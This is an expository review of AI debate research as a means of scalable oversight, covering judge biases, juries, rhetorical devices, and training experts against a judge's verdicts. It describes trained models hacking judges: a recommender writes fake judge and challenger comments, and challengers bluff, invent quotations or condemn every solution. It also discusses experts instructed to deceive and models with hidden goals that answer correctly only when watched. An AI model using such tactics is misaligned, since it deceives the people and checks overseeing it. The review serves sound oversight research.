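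Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. Only Gemini and Claude Opus, the most capable models in the study, were tested on the puzzles, so general ability could explain part of the effect that seems to come from the two conditions. In every pairing, the judge and the experts came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues call their conditions a hypothesis that fits their data, and advise developers to measure the challenger's advantage on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate.

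The June post added competition mathematics, where the results were weaker. Debate beat open consultancy for two of the three pairs of models. But with gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the bare solution and 0.746 after a full debate. With the smaller Qwen model, the scores were 0.625 and 0.575. Only the larger Qwen model's judge did better with debate (0.690) than with the bare solution (0.641). In the other two cases, the recommender's explanations had misled the consultancy judge, and debate at best offset this. For the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, debate also beat the bare solution by a wide margin.

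### Results that went the other way

In an earlier study from February 2026, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Showing the judge only the experts' answers worked at least as well as either method. When both experts were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, especially after reading the debate.

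Part of that result came from faulty answer keys. On one set of programming tasks, judges had appeared to accept 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues later examined all 1,140 tasks and found at least one problem in 57% of them. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last days, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the correct answer was listed as nine. Both experts wrote programs that gave ten and the judge accepted them, so the judge's correct decision was scored as an error.

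Elasky and colleagues abandoned some datasets because of bad labels and others because the models solved nearly everything. They also gave up a format in which both experts proposed solutions, since neither had a reason to engage with the other. The reasons for changing datasets were good, but the positive results came after several attempts. They would be more convincing if other researchers repeated the experiment on tasks chosen in advance.

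The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that an exchange in which the challenger may agree is "just" a more elaborate way of grading answers, and said scalable oversight needs tests with experts who really oppose each other. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their experts were not adversaries and described rewards they plan to use in training. One expert would gain and the other lose when they disagree, while neither would gain when they agree, and both would lose if they agreed on a wrong answer. These rewards would remove the incentive for both experts to endorse the same convincing falsehood.

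Models have had difficulty arguing well for the wrong side. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to create a large reasoning gap by asking people who had never programmed to judge questions about code. The judges saw two possible outputs of a program and heard from AI experts who argued for the wrong one half the time. The researchers dropped the design after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus didn't argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

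## How beliefs, rhetoric and juries affect the verdict

The judge may not be neutral even when the experts are evenly matched. Human and AI judges bring their own beliefs to a debate, and an argument's length, wording or position can sway them regardless of its merits. An expert rewarded for winning therefore has a reason to learn how to exploit these biases.

### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

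If a judge errs at random on 30% of verdicts, a developer who holds 25 debates on the same question and follows the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the judge always believes one falsehood, the expert defending the wrong answer can use it in all 25 debates, and the majority will be wrong every time.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry only about systematic errors, such as those that arise when a claim plays on people's emotions. In their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, an AI model simulates the human judges. The argument therefore assumes that people's own verdicts contain only limited systematic error and that the simulation does not add much more. The researchers leave open how low the error has to be.

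*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, includes limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes of human error. The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million, has invited researchers to work on the problem.

A judge's systematic errors are dangerous when an expert can trigger them by choosing what to say. Other systematic errors give the expert nothing to exploit. Suppose a judge favours whoever speaks first, and the recommender always does. The judge might then accept true recommendations 80% of the time instead of 70%, and false ones 40% of the time instead of 30%. Being honest still raises the recommender's chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points.

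*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* includes a mathematical model of a judge who reasons correctly from the evidence but starts with the wrong probabilities. For example, the judge might think a false statement nine times as likely as the true one. Suppose the honest expert can reveal facts that are each twice as likely if the true statement holds. One such fact would make a neutral judge favor the true statement, but this judge needs four. Three facts multiply the odds by only eight, so the false statement wins if the debate allows only three.

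More evidence can correct that judge, but it may not help if an expert finds what the same paper calls a "bug" in the human judge, or resorts to bribery or threats. A losing expert may also complicate the debate to make the verdict depend more on luck.

### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, María Victoria Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They chose ten subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and black-hole imaging, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which restricted an existing market. The false one is that the country paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights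 weren't viable.

Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experts had assigned positions and three turns of up to 100 words each. In consultancy, the participant could question the expert. Some participants answered a different question on the same subject after the debate, to show whether they had learned anything more general. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments, three of which had a single judge:

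| | Debate | Debate, then a related question | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 89 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 50.56% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 58.43% | 48.75% |
| *p*-value, corrected for multiple tests | 0.028 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average confidence, before and after (0 to 100) | 58, 68 | 53, 57 | 57, 73 |

In the first group, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way. Random switching would also have raised accuracy, because 54 of the 92 had started with the false statement, but only 13 or 14 of the 23 switches would then have been towards the truth.

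Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Sixteen people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, but average confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points in debate.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than it may seem from the *p*-values. The debate group started ten percentage points lower, and the difference between the groups' final accuracy (57.6% and 48.75%) is small enough to be due to chance.

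Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit appears to carry over to related questions, noting that the two debate groups ended up with nearly the same accuracy. But the *p*-value of 1.0 doesn't support this. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the experiment can't rule out that most of the 16-point gain disappeared when the question changed.

Debate didn't fully correct people who began with a false belief about the whole subject, such as thinking that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. Accuracy among people who began with a correct belief about the whole subject rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically significant by itself.

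The experiment also made the judges' task fairly easy. The dishonest expert had to defend a prescribed statement and stay consistent with the false general belief, so it couldn't look for the falsehood most likely to convince people. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them.

### Model judges and induced beliefs

AI judges already knew many of the answers, which left little for debate to improve. These are the results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

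| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant at the usual 0.05 level, so it is only suggestive. Its accuracy also fell with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = 0.041), which makes it doubtful that the opponent caused the decline in debate. Debate removed all of the advantage over guessing that Gemma had from its own knowledge.

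To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before debate to 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the instructions also told the judges to change their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its view may have failed to respond to good reasons or may have been playing its assigned role. These results are therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat a belief it had acquired in training.

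In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked a similar question about claims on COVID-19 and climate change, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. As Carro and colleagues describe the results, debate did better than consultancy with model judges too, and model judges that played a persona were more accurate than both human judges and models without a persona. The human judges gained less from debate than those in the 2026 experiment, but they also started out more accurate.

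One study tested beliefs about COVID-19, on which many people have firm opinions. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects, such as mirror molecules, where people's beliefs are weaker and debate might have more effect. Their 16-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how people would judge a debate on something they feel strongly about.

### Whether experts argue better for what they believe

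In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion to test whether models argue less well for claims they consider false. They asked four models the same 300 questions, five times each, then reworded the questions and asked again. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

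The models could then choose which position to defend before a judge whose described personality conflicted with their beliefs. They often switched to the position the judge would favour, but rarely did so without the description. An expert that can choose its position may therefore recommend whatever it expects the judge to believe already, which is a problem when the judge is wrong.

The actual judge in the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the truth advantage.

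However, the judge may simply have shared the experts' moral views, in which case they would win more often when defending those views, without arguing any better. The judge chose the same position in 78% to 86% of its repeated verdicts on a question, even though different models argued for each side. Consistent with this explanation, when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against that model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether either effect would make a judge more accurate.

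### Four rhetorical devices

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges. One AI expert accused the guilty suspect in a detective story, and the other accused an innocent one. The experts knew the whole story, but the judges knew only what the experts told them. Each expert gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal.

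The researchers then rewrote one expert's argument and rebuttal to include one of four devices. Anchoring exploits people's tendency to stay close to the first information they receive. Verbosity makes the speeches longer, and jargon makes them sound technical or legal without adding substance. The fourth is fallacious reasoning, such as presenting two options as if they were the only ones.

Each of 369 participants read one of 68 debates, based on four stories. Four debates had no device, and the other 64 used one to help the accuser of either the guilty or the innocent suspect. The table shows how far verdicts shifted towards the side with the device.

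| Device | Shift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | *p*-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 0.002 |

The combined result is good evidence that the rewritten speeches influenced people. No single rhetorical device had a statistically significant effect, so the experiment doesn't show which ones work. The verbose speeches also included an extra supporting reason, and judges may have responded to that rather than to their length.

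Liu and colleagues first tested the rewritten debates on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if the device changed at least one judge's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version. Ordinary jargon or long-windedness might therefore have less effect than these figures suggest. An expert trained against the judge might have a greater effect, since training is a much more thorough search for effective wording.

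A more serious limitation is that the other expert's speeches stayed the same, so its rebuttal answered the original argument, which the judge never saw. If the rewritten argument claimed that only two people could have opened a safe, the other expert couldn't mention a third person with a key. Liu and colleagues write that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side can respond, but their experiment didn't allow a response to the rhetoric. It shows that these devices can work in a debate, but it didn't test whether they still work after a good reply.

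There is some evidence that a reply from an opponent would help, since it could lead more people to notice the manipulation. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (*p* = 0.014). But participants gave their verdict before they were asked which side was manipulated, and those who had rejected a side may have been more willing to call it manipulative.

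An equally skilled opponent could use the same devices. If both experts make their speeches equally long or technical, the effects may cancel out, and a word limit can keep one side's speeches from being much longer than the other's. Fallacies are less likely to cancel out, because the expert defending a false answer may need them more. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used a device.

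The effect of rhetoric also depends on the size of the truth advantage. If an honest expert would normally win 58.6% of debates, an 8.6-point shift towards the liar leaves each side winning half. If the honest expert would normally win 88%, as in the story experiments of Khan and colleagues with human judges, the same proportional change in the odds still leaves the honest expert winning about 84%. The judges of the detective stories were right only about half the time overall, so the truth had almost no advantage for rhetoric to overcome.

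Rhetoric seems to have caused few errors when nobody added it deliberately. Michael and colleagues attributed 8% of the wrong verdicts in their human debates (about two) to rhetoric and style, and 38% to the judge missing a clear argument by the honest expert. Khan and colleagues attributed 5% of the wrong verdicts in debates to misleading intuitions or prior beliefs, and 25% to inattention. These figures rest on the researchers' interpretations of the transcripts, and a judge swayed by style can look inattentive.

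Misleading interpretations of the question may be a bigger problem than style. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates in which the judge had erred. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In six of the debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest expert had interpreted it to suit its answer. None of these experts had trained against their judges, and training can produce unintended manipulative habits.

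### Who speaks first

Experiments have given different results on whether it is better to speak first or second in a debate. In the 2025 study of moral questions, Carro and colleagues found that the AI judge favoured the second speaker in sequential debates. The effect was significant in five of the six model pairings.

In the detective debates, the second speaker also had the last word, but people seem to have favoured the first. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the guilty suspect spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, and no debate read in reverse order, the results can't show whether speaking first helped or the first speakers had stronger cases.

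Judges could be biased towards the second speaker even though sequential and simultaneous debates did not differ significantly in the 2024 experiments. If the liar and the honest expert speak second equally often, the bias can leave overall accuracy unchanged while making individual verdicts less reliable.

It is safer to have the experts write simultaneously, show the judge both orders in separate readings, and average the verdicts than to always let the same side speak first, which can't correct a bias that may go either way. Sequential debates would instead need a new debate with the roles reversed, because the second speech responds to the first.

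### When a jury helps

A jury can correct the errors of individual judges, but it amplifies a bias that most of them share. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three judges will be right 65% of the time, and a vote of seven 71%. But if some argument makes each judge only 40% likely to be right, a majority vote of seven will be right just 29% of the time.

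In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest expert win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce this risk. They also warn that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias. Their open questions include whether jurors should discuss the case, how much weight to give jurors' confidence, and whether juries should mix people with AI models.

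A diverse jury is harder to fool, but an expert with many falsehoods to choose from may still find one that works. Suppose an expert can choose among 100 falsehoods, each with a 10% chance of fooling any given judge. If three judges are copies of one model and share all their errors, about ten of the falsehoods will fool the whole jury. If the judges' errors are independent, only about three will fool a majority. However, the expert needs only one, and the chance that at least one exists is about 94%. With seven independent judges, that chance falls to about 24%. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to test the worst claim an expert could make, not only the average one.

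For people, the jury results look encouraging at first. Carro and colleagues grouped individual participants who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three:

| How the jury decided | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Both rows compare the same juries before and after the debate, so most of the gain comes from the debate rather than from the jury. In the three experiments that supplied the jurors, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy should reach the right majority about 63% of the time, which almost exactly matches the juries' result. Weighting votes by confidence produced two more correct juries out of 72, too few to show that weighting is better.

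Judges were more accurate when they were confident. Individual verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but fewer than three in ten verdicts met that standard. A developer could train only on these verdicts, but an expert might then learn to make judges confident, as the unopposed consultants did, without making them more accurate.

Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

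For AI judges, no jury method significantly improved accuracy between the start of the experiment and the final verdict. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8% with a majority vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted one. Seven copies did no better than three. The researchers had instructed most members of half the juries to hold the same false belief, and voting can't correct an error that most jurors share.

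When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = 0.022). Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may also have been more persuasive than right ones. In juries of three without forced consensus, minority judges gave up the right answer 26% of the time and adopted it 18% of the time, but the difference wasn't significant once the researchers controlled for the judges' confidence (*p* = 0.22).

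Discussion did help juries of seven judges drawn from different models. Their accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.3% during the debate, then rose to 64.3% after discussion (*p* = 0.006). The judges also role-played people of different backgrounds, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the role-playing helped.

AI judges disagree often enough to give a mixed jury something to correct. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury judged 60 debates and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The debates had no known answers, so nobody could tell which jurors were wrong. Carro and colleagues knew the answers in their experiment but didn't try majority voting with different models. They also didn't test how any jury would fare against experts who had learned which falsehoods it accepts.

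## Training experts on the judge's verdict

In most experiments so far, the experts had not learned from the judge they faced. Training on the judge's verdicts lets them learn what works on that judge, including tricks.

### How a verdict changes the model

In the experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, the two experts divide the reward according to the judge's eight votes, so the recommender receives 0.75 for six votes in favour. Training never changes the judge.

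Whether 0.75 is a good reward depends on what other attempts would have earned. The procedure therefore picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the model write that turn several times. The debate then continues from each version to a separate verdict. Suppose the chosen turn is the critique, and three critiques of the same solution earn the challenger 0.25, 0.25 and 1. Google DeepMind's learning algorithm is proprietary, but algorithms of this kind usually compare the versions, so the third critique would become more likely and the other two less likely. Each batch trains the same model in both roles, about half as recommender and half as challenger.

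Irving and colleagues expected self-play to provide opponents of the right difficulty. At first each side only has to beat a beginner, and its task gets harder whenever the other side improves. Self-play had already produced very strong programs for Go and chess. But unlike Go, debate depends on a judge to decide who wins.

### Early attempts with hidden stories

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported an early attempt in 2023. Two copies of a Claude 2 model argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't see. Each wrote a single argument without reading the other's. If the judge gave probability *p* to a debater's answer, that debater's reward was

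ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

When the judge gave one side a 73% probability of being right, that side earned a reward of about 1 and the other about −1. Anthropic at first added a second reward for generally good writing, but later found it unnecessary.

Anthropic trained both the debaters and the judge, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions to train the judge. The debaters became more convincing, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The gain came from training the judge, because the accuracy figures compare earlier and later versions of the judge on the same range of debaters. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make any version of the judge more accurate.

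Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained, and this time accuracy rose, as they report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they first trained to imitate human verdicts because the original model agreed with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of them said that the judge in the study by Khan and colleagues had believed consultants about 90% of the time. A judge that believes consultants so readily makes consultancy look worse than it has to.

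The debaters were copies of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, a small model. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would end up being in the debater's answer after each. If these confidences were *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, training pushed the model to prefer the first speech with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−7(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

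With confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, the target is about 80%. The model therefore learned more from large differences in persuasiveness than from small ones. The consultants learned similarly, but without an opponent.

| Effect of training | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model wins | 31% to 67%, against other versions of itself | 36% to 50%, in convincing the judge |
| Judge's accuracy | Up 4 percentage points | No clear change |
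| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70% |
| Correlation between win rates with this judge and with GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The last row suggests that what the consultants learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained against, while the debaters learned to argue in ways that also convinced a different model. The fall in the consultants' quotations is barely statistically significant, but the consultants also became repetitive. By the end of training, 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

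Refutation seems to have contributed little. Debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply to anything, led to equally accurate verdicts.

Arnesen and colleagues also assigned each debater an answer to defend. Training could therefore make the model better at arguing, but it couldn't teach the model to answer correctly, which is what a developer wants.

### A recommender that writes its own answer

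Kenton and colleagues trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and measured how often the trained model was right. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems. The model initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge, so the gap between them came mostly from what the model could learn.

The study compared debate with two other ways of training the recommender. In one, the recommender was rewarded for winning the judge's votes, with no challenger arguing against it. In the other, a program rewarded the recommender by checking its answers against the correct ones, which shows roughly how well the recommender could do with a perfect reward.

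| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no challenger | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between a weak judge and a perfect reward:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is uncertain because it relies on a single run with correct answers. Debate would have closed 37% of the gap if a second run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the peak without a challenger. They acknowledge that this probability is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

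### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is closely related to the reward for honesty. Let *a* and *b* again be the probabilities that the judge accepts a correct and a wrong answer, *q* the share of answers that are correct, and *r* the share that the judge accepts. Then

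MCC = (*a* − *b*) √( *q*(1 − *q*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)) ).

In the invented example from the section on rewards, the MCC is 0.12 for consultancy and 0.48 with a challenger. When the MCC is zero, *a* equals *b* and experts get no more reward for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Without a challenger, the recommender's reward from the judge kept rising while its accuracy at mathematics and the judge's MCC fell. With a challenger, the MCC held up for much longer, and the recommender's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

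Kenton and colleagues could see when accuracy peaked because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers sees only the reward. In the runs without a challenger, the reward showed no sign of a problem, so this developer would have kept training and ended up with a model less accurate than the 72.6% in the table. With debate training, it matters much less when the developer stops, so the practical advantage of debate is larger than the two-point difference between the peaks.

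Slower learning may account for part of this stability. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. They also trained the recommender on only half of each batch. Both changes would also delay reward hacking. The three runs without a challenger differed only in their random seed, so they don't show what would have happened if that training had been slower.

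Tricks that fool a judge also seem to transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the reward was based on the correct answers, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones. This difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. The model also learned to hack the judge faster when it trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weakness may be the same on every problem, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems and use it on the others.

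### What the recommender learned without a challenger

In the transcripts that Kenton and colleagues published, the recommender hacked by using authoritative language, skipping steps, and sometimes declaring the problem itself flawed. Its most common trick was to write comments as though they came from the judge or the challenger. It did this in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

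In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter in a pile, and the boss adds nine numbered letters to the pile in order during the day. At lunch, a colleague hears only that the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The recommender assumed that letter 9 would arrive right after lunch and counted 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon.

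After its calculation, the recommender wrote a long series of imaginary reviews. The solution included the sentence "Bob can't find flaws," using the challenger's name from the recommender's instructions, although no challenger took part. It also included invented comments from the judge calling the logic good and the answer easy to follow. The real judge repeated the argument step by step and accepted it.

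The judge's behaviour also changed, although its parameters stayed the same. During training, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Training had apparently led the recommender to write in a style that made the judge check less.

With a challenger, the recommender didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Slow learning is a less likely explanation for this than for the stable MCC, because the impersonation appeared early in training without a challenger and was still absent late in training with one.

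### What the challenger learned, and why it needed a word limit

Early in training, the challenger often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even with the "Honest Broker" prompt, because the reward outweighed the instruction.

The challenger learned two main approaches. One was to point out steps the recommender had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, which often convinced the judge. The other was to complain about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

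At its best, the challenger was very useful. In one problem, the recommender had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it, so its answer was slightly too low. In fewer than 100 words, the challenger pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that value. The judge checked this and rejected the solution. In another case, the recommender correctly found both solutions to a logarithm problem, but the challenger claimed that it had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge checked the algebra and found that this was false.

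These results depended on the word limits. Without them, long critiques had won almost every round. When the challenger always wins, *a* and *b* are both close to zero, and the recommender earns nothing for being right. Kenton and colleagues therefore speak of balancing the game so that neither side can win regardless of the truth. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar accuracy, but at 150 words the challenger became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

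Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless the developer restricts the players. The right restriction is hard to find without an answer key. If the recommender is usually right, a challenger that wins nearly every round is clearly winning too often, but the developer may not know how often the recommender is right. The developer could check a sample of problems with known answers, which would help as long as the judge makes similar mistakes on the rest.

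Several simpler remedies failed:

- Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness.
- Making the recommender write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the model eventually hacked the judge more severely.
- In preliminary debates, allowing draws or using a challenger that didn't learn worked no better than having no challenger.

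### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

The standard judge was good enough at mathematics to check much of the work alone, so Kenton and colleagues also tried a version that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve the problems on its own and had to rely on what the experts wrote.

Without a challenger, the recommender hacked the weak judge very quickly. Adding a challenger slowed the decline in the judge's performance, and adding a rebuttal from the recommender slowed it further. The recommender's accuracy was lowest without a challenger, higher with one, and highest with the rebuttal as well. With the rebuttal, it came close to the accuracy it had reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal had not helped with the standard judge, whose performance was already holding up.

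Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed verdicts, but their experts had not trained for the debate. A trained challenger gives the recommender much more to answer. With the weak judge, the challenger mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the recommender had misread the problem, and wrote in capital letters. The judge easily believed the challenger when there was no rebuttal.

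In one debate, the recommender had correctly solved a pair of equations. The challenger didn't identify an error but urged the judge to examine a derivative that the argument supposedly depended on. The recommender replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the answer. In other rebuttals, the recommender also used capital letters and accusations. Despite the experts' conduct, the exchange helped, because the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had heard from both sides.

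### Experts told to mislead

Christiano assumed that experts are indifferent to the truth. Kenton and colleagues also tried experts instructed to work against the truth. They told the recommender to solve each problem privately, introduce one subtle mistake, and present the wrong answer convincingly.

At first the recommender was often clumsy. One problem asked for the smallest whole number *n* such that *n*, its square root, its cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. In its working, the recommender ruled out every case it tried, then answered 1024 anyway. The judge nearly accepted this because it claimed to remember 1024 as the official answer, but it then worked out that the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2, and rejected the solution. In other solutions, the recommender gave itself away by writing that it was supposed to be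 wrong.

Training then made the recommender ignore the instruction. With or without a challenger, its accuracy started much lower than in ordinary training but reached about the same peak. In one set of runs this took about a fifth of the training. As long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, disobeying is rewarded more, and solving the problem is easier than hiding a mistake. The later decline also returned. Once a recommender without a challenger had learned to ignore the instruction, it began to hack the judge.

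The challenger did not improve in the same way. In some runs with the weak judge, Kenton and colleagues told the challenger to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Throughout training, it alleged arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge kept accepting these claims. The recommender still became about as accurate as in ordinary debates.

This is a relatively mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say. A model that deceives because it follows a misleading prompt has no goal that depends on the deception, so it can stop as soon as the reward favours something else. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in earlier training might answer correctly only while it expected the judge to check.

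### Challengers paid for the truth

Kenton and colleagues also studied how good a challenger could become when they based its reward on the correct answers. They kept the recommender frozen.

In one version, the challenger had to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the right verdict, so it had to support correct solutions and expose wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

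The model could therefore learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but had trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its initial view too rarely. If a judge often ignores correct explanations, even a more knowledgeable challenger can't move *a* and *b* far apart.

Asking the judge whether the final answer is correct may add to the difficulty. A faulty solution can still end in the right number, so a judge who has confirmed a fault must still solve the problem to be sure whether the answer is right, which is work that debate was meant to spare it.

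### When the challenger condemned everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a recommender and a challenger on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, but their result was less reassuring. They used an open model with 30 billion parameters for the experts and one with eight billion for the judge. In their longer format, the challenger spoke again after the rebuttal and had the last word.

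The recommender became more accurate than one trained without a challenger, but less accurate than one trained on correct answers. After about 50 training steps of the longer format, though, the judge became worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The challenger had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to agree with the solution in its first critique and then denounce it in its final speech, when the recommender could no longer reply.

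The recommender kept improving under a judge that rejected most of its correct work. The training method subtracts the average reward of eight attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between their rewards matter. Suppose that *a* falls from 0.80 to 0.30 and *b* falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns 0.20 more on average than a wrong one. A developer who wants only the trained recommender could tolerate such a challenger as long as some difference remains, but a user who needs a verdict on one answer could not.

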